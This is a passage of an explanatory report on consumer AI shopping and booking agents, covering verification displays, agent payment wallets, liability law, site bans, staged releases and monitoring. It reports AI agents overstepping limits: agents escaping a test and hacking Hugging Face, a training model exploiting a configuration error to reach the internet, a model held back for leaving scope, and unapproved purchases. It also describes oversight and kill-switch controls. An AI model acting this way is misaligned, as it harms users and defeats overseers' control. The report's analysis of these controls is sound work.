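| Return | "Sunday 14 March" | Sunday 14 February 2027 | **Different** |
| Cabin bag | Not mentioned | Not included | Agent's assumption |
| Route | "from Boston to Chicago" | Boston to Chicago, direct | Same |
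| Price | "under $250" | $188 | Same |

As with approval requests, a program should copy the booking details from the airline's page, and the column beside them should quote the user. If the agent fills in both columns after misreading March as February, the table will show February in both, which will look like a match. The ticks in Microsoft's third study had a similar weakness, because they repeated the agent's own account from its log.

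The comparison should also run on the checkout page, before the agent pays. If it runs only after payment, the user learns of the mistake after losing $188. A record made after payment is still useful if the airline allows changes or the user needs to show who made the mistake.

No study here has tested this particular table. The closest evidence comes from the Microsoft studies, where participants caught no more errors with the checklist linked to the full log than with the old display. There are good reasons to expect an independent comparison to do better, but a developer would have to confirm that.

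### Warranted trust or reassurance

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that OpenAI has listed the "legibility of agent activity" among its practices for governing agents. People can't correct mistakes they can't see. NewCore's employees would not have learned about the background requests without the gateway's notifications and log. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects before they were shown how their first three programs had really performed, and 51% afterward. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the feedback probably helped, because several participants said it had made them check more carefully.

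However, their confidence hardly changed, and it remained about as high when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps doesn't adequately help people check its work and creates "an illusion of accountability". They also cite a 2025 study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju in which involving users in an agent's planning didn't produce appropriate trust. These findings, together with the rise in confidence over missed errors, are enough to reject the general claim that showing people more makes their trust better founded. It may do so when the display makes a particular error easy to see, but a tidy sequence of sensible steps is at least as likely to reassure them.

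Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether a record of the agent's actions helps them catch its mistakes. In Microsoft's second study, participants ranked the original full log as the best support for checking answers, although people in the first study had missed many errors with it. Users who have never noticed a mistake can't tell whether the agent made none or they missed some.

A complete log is worth keeping even if most users never open it. A developer can search it for similar failures after one user complains, and an outside auditor can check a sample of runs against the websites' own records. Users could reasonably base their trust on these checks without reading the log themselves.

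Before claiming that a display helps users catch mistakes, a developer should plant errors in finished runs and count how many of them users find. The test should also include correct runs, to count false alarms, and compare users' confidence when they accept wrong results with their confidence when they accept right ones. Microsoft's study had 24 wrong answers per display. A developer would need about 140 wrong answers per display to detect an improvement in the catch rate from 54% to 70% with reasonable certainty, and more if the same few people judged them all.

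## Paying through an agent and answering for its mistakes

If an agent books a flight in the wrong month and nobody notices in time, someone has to pay for the ticket. The payment systems that companies built for agents in 2026 protect card numbers well, but they do much less to settle whether the user, the airline, the card issuer or the agent's developer pays for such a mistake.

### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

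On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and at first offered it only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Suppose the user who wanted to fly from Boston to Chicago in March had paid with the wallet, and the dot had again picked February.

1. The user adds a card once and asks the dot for the flight. The dot finds one for $188 and fills in the airline's checkout page.
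2. Before paying, the dot shows the user the items, the total and the chosen card. The user sees a price well under the $250 limit and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan.
3. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The airline charges the token, and the charge appears on the real card, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains.
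4. The airline's fraud checks may still reject the payment. OpenAI warns that such systems can mistake a genuine agent purchase for fraud and decline or cancel it.
5. The approval leaves a record of what the user authorised the dot to buy.
6. That evening the user reads the airline's email and notices the word "February". According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, merchants remain responsible for returns and customer service, so the user has to ask the airline for the money back.

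The user may be able to get the $188 back. A US Department of Transportation rule covers tickets that passengers book directly with an airline at least a week before departure. The airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let the passenger cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, even if it sells the ticket as non-refundable. Most airlines choose the refund. A user who noticed the mistake two days later would probably lose the money.

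Meta's Muse gets one-time card numbers through Link, Stripe's payment service for consumers. A one-time number is useless to a thief who later steals it from the shop's records. For purchases inside ChatGPT in 2025, Stripe issued tokens that each worked with only one merchant and for one basket total. These limits also stopped the agent from adding a second item after the user had approved the first. But no token can stop an agent from buying a $188 ticket for the wrong month.

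These steps keep the real card number from the agent and the shop, so neither can leak it, and they give the user a chance to see each charge before the wallet makes it. They don't help much if the user approves the wrong item in haste. They also don't apply to purchases outside the wallet, such as the eggs that Operator bought with a card saved at the shop. Deleting saved cards would prevent most of these purchases, although an agent may still be able to spend store credit.

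OpenAI intends to loosen the approval step. It expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). A user who had pre-approved "flights under $250" would have had no chance to notice the February date before the dot paid.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

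In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, which it called an industry first. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- The user pays with a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The agent's developer has registered it with American Express and connected it through the company's developer kit.
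- American Express has received the user's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of the instructions that the user has approved.
- The purchase deviates from that record.
- The user has first started a return with the shop, where that is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that follow directly from the error. American Express may reject claims where the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one. Mușat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, writes that the company would treat the purchase as fraud if an attacker had compromised the agent. It would also protect merchants from chargebacks, she writes, in which a card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the shop. American Express would presumably absorb the loss, since both the cardholder and the shop would be protected.

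American Express's terms describe cover "in the future" and leave the full conditions for later. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use the company's tools for agent purchases, but that doesn't establish that the cover has started or that it includes dots. Until American Express confirms this, Wallet users can't be sure they are covered.

The flight example also shows a difficulty with the idea of recorded intent. In October, American Express published a framework for capturing it. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the user approves instructions before the agent buys anything, and the system issues a token as proof, which the agent needs to obtain a card credential. The system then checks the purchase against the instructions. If the user had approved "Boston to Chicago, 12 to 14 March 2027, under $250", a February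 ticket would clearly deviate from the instructions, and the claim would be strong.

ChatGPT Wallet asks for approval once the basket is full. If the basket shows 12 February and the user approves it, having asked for a different date, the purchase still matches the approval, so the record would count against the user in a dispute. A developer can avoid this by saving the original request as well as the approved basket.

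The recorded instructions also have to include the detail the agent got wrong. ABC Money's examples of such instructions are the merchant and the maximum budget, and the February ticket satisfies both. Laurence Booth, who runs the payments group Trust Payments and spent 16 years at American Express, thinks that establishing what a customer actually wanted is one of the hardest questions the industry still has to answer.

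Reliable refunds for agents' errors would make less reliable agents worth using. For the earlier $10 task with a $200 error, the break-even success rate was 95.2%. If the issuer refunded every error and each claim took $20 worth of the user's time, the break-even rate would fall to 67%. If the issuer rejected half the claims, an error would cost the user $120 on average, and the break-even rate would be 92%.

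The issuer would then have to worry about reliability instead. An agent that got 5% of its $200 purchases wrong would cost American Express an average of up to $10 per purchase, probably more than it earns on the sale. The company would therefore have a strong reason to register only good agents and drop those that produce many claims. OpenAI has less of a financial stake because, according to Engadget, it doesn't yet take a cut of Wallet purchases.

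### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Most of these disputes fall under laws that predate consumer AI agents. Those laws are fairly clear when the user has approved a purchase, but much less clear when the agent has acted alone.

US, UK and EU rules on unauthorised payments don't protect someone who uses a fingerprint to approve a flight without realising the date is wrong, because they still consented to the payment. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive require banks to refund payments the payer didn't consent to, although the payer may have to bear up to £35 or €50 in some cases, and more after gross negligence.

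For many online payments, UK and EU rules also require authentication tied to the amount and the payee. The user therefore approves paying $188 to a particular airline, but the approval doesn't have to include the travel date.

It is harder to decide whether a payment was unauthorised when the agent made it on its own, as in the egg purchase. Under the US credit card rule, a charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Geoffrey Fowler had only asked Operator to find eggs, but he had logged it in to an account with a saved card, and he got the eggs. Under the US debit card rule, payments by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. A bank could argue that this covers an agent with the user's login. The user could reply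 that software isn't a "person", or that it ignored its instructions. Courts and regulators have not settled the point.

A user generally can't cancel a sale just because a program made it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. New York has its own electronic signatures law, and the federal E-Sign Act also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In the UK, the Law Commission concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate smart contracts, agreements that a program carries out automatically. The Commission's advice is respected, but it isn't binding and covers a related subject rather than AI agents. In the EU, contract formation is mainly a matter for national law.

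The law is less clear on whether users are bound by an agent's action that goes against their instructions. The US act lets individuals avoid being bound by an error they made while dealing with a shop's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct it. But the provision concerns a person's own error, and most checkouts offer a review page where the buyer can correct mistakes.

**Returns and disputes.** A card dispute works best against a shop that did something wrong, such as sending nothing or sending defective goods. A shop that delivers what the agent ordered has fulfilled the contract. In the UK and the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can usually return an unwanted coat. This right doesn't cover passenger transport or hotel and restaurant bookings for a particular date, which are among the tasks people most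 often give to agents. The United States has no such general right for online purchases.

Terms of service usually limit claims against the developer. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 capped most claims at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. Someone paying $200 a month could therefore have recovered at most $2,400, even if the claim succeeded. Myle, in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments*, notes that the launch materials don't fully explain what happens with refunds, returns or agent errors.

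UK law gives consumers somewhat stronger grounds for a claim. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, traders must provide services with reasonable care and skill and can't simply exclude that duty in their terms. It is untested whether a web agent that errs once in 50 bookings meets that standard. A new EU directive, which member states had to apply from 9 December 2026, extends strict product liability to software. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not a wasted air fare. It might therefore help someone whose agent deleted their family photos.

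The industry does not claim to have a complete answer. Luke Gebb, who leads innovation at American Express, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) in April that cases where only the agent has erred had "not been figured out". Mușat quotes him as saying that the company is adding its tools to the existing liability model without redefining it.

### Whether a site can refuse the agent

An agent can also complete a purchase correctly on a site that doesn't allow agents. The most important case on this is Amazon's against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

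Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to mark its agent's traffic with a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

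On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the reasoning. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the court took to mean a person. Comet's assistant is a tool that runs in a browser on the user's own machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon.

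Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court, because the ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims.

The decision gives agents only limited protection. Muse and dots browse from computers that their developers run, so a court could find that the developer accesses the site. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to set rules in its terms of service, and The Fashion Law expects companies to rely on such terms more (*Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*). Amazon has since blocked Muse under conditions that bind the shopper rather than Meta, so the shopper could be the one who breaks the rules. If courts applied the ruling's reasoning to payments, they might also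 treat an agent's unapproved purchase as the user's own, but a ruling on anti-hacking law doesn't require that.

United Airlines went further on 11 November by requiring written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys on its site or app, even if a person supervises every step, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United's contract with passengers lists agent bookings among those it will cancel without notice, though it will honour earlier agent bookings. A user could therefore approve the correct flight and date, pay safely and still lose the seat.

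Engadget appears to have been wrong to list Delta with United among companies that ban agents outright. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, called its approach "more nuanced". Shaikh, in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, quotes him as saying that Delta answers agents looking for fares and wants to learn what they do. news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung* reports that Delta supports some interactions with assistants that identify themselves properly, but holds passengers responsible for whatever the assistants book.

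United's stated reasons are that shared logins can expose customers' data, that agents may make unintended purchases or spend frequent-flyer miles, and that passengers must personally confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing dangerous. The incidents described earlier support the worry about unintended purchases. The check-in rule is a poor reason to ban agents from buying tickets, because the passenger can still answer that question personally. Commercial motives probably matter too. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want "another middleman", and an analyst told CBS News that the airline also wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated searches (*United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

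Perplexity similarly accuses Amazon of objecting to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, and says that users have a right to choose their own AI, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon argues that Comet endangers customers' security and entered their accounts covertly. The complaint about covert access is reasonable, because a shop can't investigate an agent's mistakes if it can't distinguish the agent from a customer. But Amazon doesn't oppose all automated shopping, since its own assistant, Rufus, can also complete purchases.

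OpenAI asks sites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to sign their requests so that sites can verify where they come from. This would address Amazon's complaint about disguised agents. It would also make agents that identify themselves the easiest to block, so developers will have little reason to adopt it unless enough sites let them in.

So far the dispute affects few purchases. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that agents arranged 504 of them. With so few transactions, many of the situations in this table have probably never reached a court or a card network's dispute panel.

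| Error | Where the user should go first | If that fails | How strong the claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves a flight in the wrong month | The airline, within 24 hours if the US rule applies | American Express's cover, once it is active, if the recorded instructions contain the right month | Weak after the first day, because the user authorised the payment |
| The agent buys with a card saved at a shop, without asking | The shop, to cancel or return the item | The card issuer, as an unauthorised payment, and then the agent's developer | Uncertain, because the user gave the agent access to the account |
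| The agent pays a fake shop and nothing arrives | The card issuer, as goods not delivered | In the UK, a claim against the credit card issuer for items costing over £100 and up to £30,000 | Strong, because the shop broke the contract whoever placed the order |
| The airline cancels a correct ticket because an agent booked it | The airline, for a refund | The card issuer, as a service not provided | Uncertain, because the airline's contract allows the cancellation |

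## Releasing in stages, and deciding when to widen or withdraw

The total harm from an agent's mistakes depends on how many people use it. Developers therefore often begin with a research preview, a release labeled experimental and limited to certain users, places, sites or actions, partly to learn from how people use it. A preview is worth its risk if it exposes failures that tests missed while few people can be harmed by them, and the developer fixes those failures before giving more people access.

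### What a small release can find

Suppose an agent makes an unapproved purchase once in 10,000 tasks, the rate that produced 2,800 bad failures in the earlier mass-release example. A test of 300 runs has only a 3% chance of catching one. If 5,000 preview users each give the agent ten tasks, it will make about five, enough for the developer to investigate.

The preview helps only if the developer finds out about the five purchases. If users report one in ten, the developer has about a 40% chance of hearing about at least one. A program that compares every order with the user's approvals should find nearly all of these purchases.

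A company can also try an agent on its own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is good evidence that tests alone are not enough, although it supports internal trials more directly than public ones.

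Small previews miss some problems. Operator's first users paid $200 a month for ChatGPT, and people that keen on the technology may well write clearer instructions than the general public. Some errors also take a long time to appear. If an agent signs a user up for a free month that turns into a paid subscription, a two-week preview will end before the first charge.

### Five launches compared

| Agent | First users and places | What it held back | Reason given for the limits | Later widening |
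|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States | Banking transactions; users typed passwords and card details themselves | OpenAI wanted confidence in safety and usability at scale | More countries in February 2025; its successor, ChatGPT agent, opened to cheaper plans in July 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | Financial, adult and pirated-content sites | Anthropic wanted to find attacks and failures that internal tests miss | All Max subscribers in November 2025, then all paid plans in December |
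| Chrome auto browse | Paying subscribers in the United States | Purchases and sign-ins without approval | Google called it a preview | None confirmed |
| Muse | The public, with a free tier, but not in the UK | Purchases without approval; one-time codes in email | Meta mentions contact with regulators | Adults in the UK, November 2026 |
| Dots | Pro and Business Premium subscribers, but not in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK or Switzerland | Anything beyond read-only research when working unprompted | OpenAI wanted feedback from its small Plus test | A few Plus subscribers on 19 November 2026; all of them, and the excluded countries, on 2 December |

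A company may keep a release narrow for reasons other than caution. BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* reports that OpenAI promised to widen access to Operator once it was confident the agent was safe and usable, but speculates that the computing resources each user needed might also explain the delay. The same doubt applies to usage limits. When ChatGPT agent launched, Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and Plus subscribers got 40, according to The Decoder. The limit of 40 reduces how much can go wrong for each person, but OpenAI may have chosen it to save money.

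Country limits are harder still to interpret. ChatGPT agent also reached the EEA and Switzerland late, and Meta says only that it has "engaged constructively" with the authorities about Muse. These delays probably have more to do with regulation than with reliability. But an agent can become less reliable in a new country. American sites display 12 March as 3/12 and British sites as 12/3, so an agent that handles dates well on American sites could book the wrong month on British ones. Developers should test for this before releasing an agent in a new country.

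### Evidence for widening

Anthropic gave the clearest numerical case for widening access. When it opened Claude for Chrome to all Max subscribers, it published the comparison, described earlier, of its original and improved safeguards. Outsiders could see what had changed since the pilot and decide whether an attack success rate of 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 was low enough. The figures covered only attacks, not how often the extension would fill in a form incorrectly.

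OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with a safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which explains that the company expanded on the controls from Operator's preview. OpenAI also published a score of 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An agent that does very well on this test can still make mistakes when carrying out a task, such as clicking the wrong day in a calendar.

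OpenAI justified widening the release of dots mostly with qualitative claims. When the small Plus test began, Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, as "seeing a lot more positives" about the agents' proactive work. Thirteen days later, OpenAI announced the full release and said dots were faster and more reliable than in September, but not by how much. Positive feedback is weak evidence of reliability because users don't complain about errors they don't notice.

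OpenAI also said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given. This would be an improvement if they still asked whenever they needed permission, which OpenAI could show by repeating its Operator test on dots.

Around the same time, Dots, which had started on GPT-6 Astra, became able to run on GPT-6.1 Terra as well. Signing in with saved passwords became easier, and ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI had launched for Pro subscribers less than three weeks before, opened to Plus subscribers in the United States. If wrong purchases rose in December, OpenAI would have to work out whether the new users, the new model or the new payment option was responsible. Introducing these changes one at a time would make the cause much easier to find.

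An OpenAI manager told Engadget that dots choose between models in the same way on the Pro and Plus plans (*OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Experience with Pro subscribers is therefore relevant to Plus subscribers, at least where they give dots similar tasks. Before Plus subscribers got access, the cheapest individual plan with dots cost $100 a month, compared with $20 for Plus, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026). The lower price may well bring in people with less experience of agents.

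Meta gave no performance figures when it brought Muse to the UK. In its announcement, it described the approval rules, the separate security agent and the record of Muse's actions, and told users to check Muse's output. These controls matter, but describing them doesn't show how often they work. Unlike the small trial of Claude for Chrome, Muse's release reached so many people in its first two weeks that even a rare failure could have affected many of them before Meta could fix it.

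### Two reversals with different reasons

OpenAI retired its Atlas browser for commercial reasons. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) cites James Sun of OpenAI, who said that getting people to switch browsers was much harder than adding features to the ones they already used. He also said that building a browser didn't suit the company's strengths. OpenAI released Atlas only for macOS, although it had promised versions for Windows and phones.

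Press accounts differ on how long Atlas lasted because their writers counted to different dates. OpenAI launched it in October 2025. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) reports that the company announced the closure on Thursday, 9 July 2026, and scheduled it for 9 August. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) gives the browser's age as nine months, which is about right for the announcement. *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) gives ten, which is closer to the closing date.

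OpenAI closed Atlas but kept offering what it could do. It put a browser that can log in to accounts into its desktop app and gave its agents another one in the cloud. The closure is therefore not evidence that web agents had proved too unreliable. Anyone who avoided Atlas because of prompt injection has just as much reason to ask how well the replacements resist it.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was explicitly about reliability. In September 2026, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", CBS News reported. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals" and that he wouldn't read too much into it.

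Neither statement gives the model's score or the minimum it missed, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. "A little bit worse" could mean that the model ignored a user's limits in 2% of runs instead of 1%, which would add 10,000 violations a day at a million daily runs. Holding back a finished model is expensive, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a release than any written policy would be.

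### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI evaluates the model together with its safeguards, because a model that is safe without internet access may not be safe with a browser and access to someone's email.

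1. **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. It can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends mostly on restricting what the model can reach. Training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out.
2. **Internal deployment.** OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now relies more on the model's own behaviour, on real-time monitoring and on controls against leaking data.
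3. **External deployment.** The model becomes available to people and organisations outside the company.

OpenAI tightened these arrangements after two failures in the first stage. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A control built into the systems that run its models can now stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

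Deciding to give that order can take much longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. This rule covers research rather than consumer products. A shopping agent could place dozens of orders in that hour, so a developer who adapts the rule for shopping should hold all purchases while staff investigate.

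It is sensible to release an agent to employees before customers, because employees then face the risks first. But this is less useful for finding ordinary errors, which are very different from an agent escaping onto the internet. OpenAI's engineers may use an agent for months without asking it to invite 20 children to a birthday party, so they could miss that it merges two guests with the same first name.

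### A release decision with a veto

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific way to make such decisions. Their working draft is for banks, but they note that it could work elsewhere if experts adapted the details. They assess a specific deployment, meaning a model with its tools, settings and access rights, because the same model can be harmless with read-only access and dangerous with permission to move money.

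The developer first states the conditions under which the agent is supposed to be reliable: its degree of autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The developer also sets minimum results, an expiry date for the approval, and a list of changes that void it. A high average can't make up for missing a safety minimum.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent books restaurants and buys air tickets costing up to $250 on American sites. It must get the user's approval before every booking or purchase, and a program holds card payments until the user approves. The developer ran a preview with 2,000 users and 40,000 tasks, and staff checked samples of the runs against the sites' own records. The developer now wants to offer the agent to 100,000 people.

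| Measure | Minimum set before the preview | Result | Lower limit at 95% confidence | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct restaurant bookings | 95% | 582 of 600 (97%) | 95.6% | Yes |
| Correct ticket purchases | 97% | 792 of 800 (99%) | 98.2% | Yes |
| Agent's reports that match the sites' records | 99% | 1,393 of 1,400 (99.5%) | 99.1% | Yes |
| Planted mistakes that users catch when asked for approval | 60% | 134 of 200 (67%) | 61% | Yes |
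| Severe errors | None in at least 30,000 tasks | One in 40,000 | | **No** |

The developer defined severe errors in advance as unapproved purchases, messages to people the user hadn't chosen, and deletions or cancellations the user hadn't requested. In the one severe error, the agent changed a flight and paid the difference with airline credit. The program that holds card payments didn't cover airline credit. The error lowers the overall success rate by only 0.0025 percentage points, too little to notice in an average, but the veto still stops the release.

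The developer can offer free restaurant bookings to more people, because they involve no payment, and switch off ticket purchases until the fix is ready. The agent is then allowed fewer actions, all of which have met their minimums.

The developer would do better to have the program hold every order, whatever the payment method, and then test it directly with credit, vouchers and loyalty points, than to rely on more runs to confirm the fix. It would take about 120,000 tasks without the error to be 95% confident that it now occurs less than once in 40,000.

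A rule of no severe errors is easier to pass when the preview includes fewer tasks, so the table also requires at least 30,000 tasks. After n tasks without a severe error, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A next stage with k times as many tasks could therefore produce up to about 3k severe errors, however large n is. Doubling the release could produce up to about six, and going directly from 2,000 users to 100,000, with the same use per person, could produce up to about 150.

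If an agent makes 150 errors and a spending limit caps each loss at $250, the errors would cost at most $37,500, which the developer could set aside for refunds. If each error could cost $50,000, the total could reach $7.5 million, and the developer should widen the release in much smaller steps or restrict what the agent can access.

### When to roll back

The developer should decide what will reverse the release before it begins, since people find it harder to withdraw a product once customers like it. For the agent above, the triggers might be:

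| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| An unconfirmed report of a purchase without approval | Holds purchases for everyone if staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes |
| One confirmed severe error | Switches off that kind of action until a fix has passed its tests |
| Ticket errors pass the 3% limit | Returns ticket purchases to the preview group |
| Users catch fewer than 60% of planted mistakes | Applies the stricter minimums for an unattended agent |
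| A new model, tool or payment method | Suspends approval for the affected actions and retests them |
| An airline redesigns its checkout | Pauses purchases there and reruns the tests for that site |
| A month passes | Renews the approval only with recent results |

Several of these come from Hsu and colleagues. In both of their fully worked examples, approval expires after a month or on any material change, whichever comes first. They also describe a bank's payments agent whose approval lapses as soon as the supplier ships a new model, and the bank's governance committee can see the lapse the same day. A consumer company that updates its model every few weeks would find it demanding to retest each time, although it could automate most of the work.

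The draft also judges human approval by what reviewers do. If the records show that reviewers approve almost everything immediately, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. To check that reviewers are paying attention, the developer sometimes shows them a harmless but incorrect proposal and blocks the action if they approve it. For a web agent, the proposal might be a booking for Saturday when the user asked for Friday.

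Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. If a developer switches off purchases after the agent has cancelled a user's old flight but before it has bought the new one, the rollback leaves the user without a seat. Each kind of task therefore needs a safe stopping point, and the agent should tell the user which steps remain.

Users may also find it hard to withdraw completely. Engadget reports that a dot's user can't delete individual memories and has to delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained. Deleting the dot still doesn't remove chats, files or memories that ChatGPT saved separately.

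### Monitoring after release

An agent's error rate can rise even when its developer changes nothing. Suppose staff check 200 randomly chosen purchases a week, and 1% of purchases are normally wrong, so they expect two errors a week. If six or more errors set off an alarm, staff would get a false alarm about once every 60 weeks.

Now suppose the error rate triples because a large travel site has changed its calendar. The alarm would go off in slightly more than half of the weeks, so detecting the problem would take almost two weeks on average. If 100,000 users each bought one ticket a week, the agent would make around 3,600 extra wrong purchases in that time. Checking every purchase automatically would reveal the problem much sooner. Staff could then concentrate on errors a program can't recognise, such as a hotel that meets all the user's stated requirements but is next to a motorway.

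The results should also be broken down by site. If the agent starts to fail every time on a site that handles 1% of purchases, the overall error rate rises from 1% to only about 2%, even though every purchase on that site fails.

OpenAI applies a similar principle to extreme risks. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it bases risk assessments partly on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that automated monitoring, employees or users can flag an incident, and that response teams then investigate its cause and extent and contain it. But the risks OpenAI estimates under the framework concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Booking the wrong flight is far too minor to qualify, so consumer agents need their own process.

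OpenAI (2026) initially released GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots first used, to a limited set of organisations. Its release notes of 3 September also describe added monitoring for a more ordinary problem, cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its user. If OpenAI published how many cases it found, and among how many tasks, that would help outsiders judge whether agents that run on the model should be allowed to do more.

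Outside assessors are now getting better access, but to study different questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models, training and monitoring from the inside. Apollo, for example, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. As ITPro describes the work, none of the four will measure how often a dot buys the wrong thing.

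The public also depends on companies to disclose incidents. California sued OpenAI in the same week that ITPro reported the agreements. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A useful incident report would give the agent's version and permissions, the user's request, the harm, and the number of similar runs the developer found in its records. It should also reach the people affected, which apparently didn't happen in the Australian gym case.

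### How supervision changes with experience

There is very little data on how people's supervision of web agents changes over time. The closest figures are for programmers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that newer users of Claude Code let it work without approving each step themselves in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have stopped checking every step and started to intervene when something looked wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show that they caught more mistakes. People who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

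The same habits would be riskier on the web. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but a shopper who interrupts after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket is too late. In the experiment with planted commands described earlier, people also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A developer who measures supervision in the first week should measure it again after several months, particularly if the agent now asks for approval less often.

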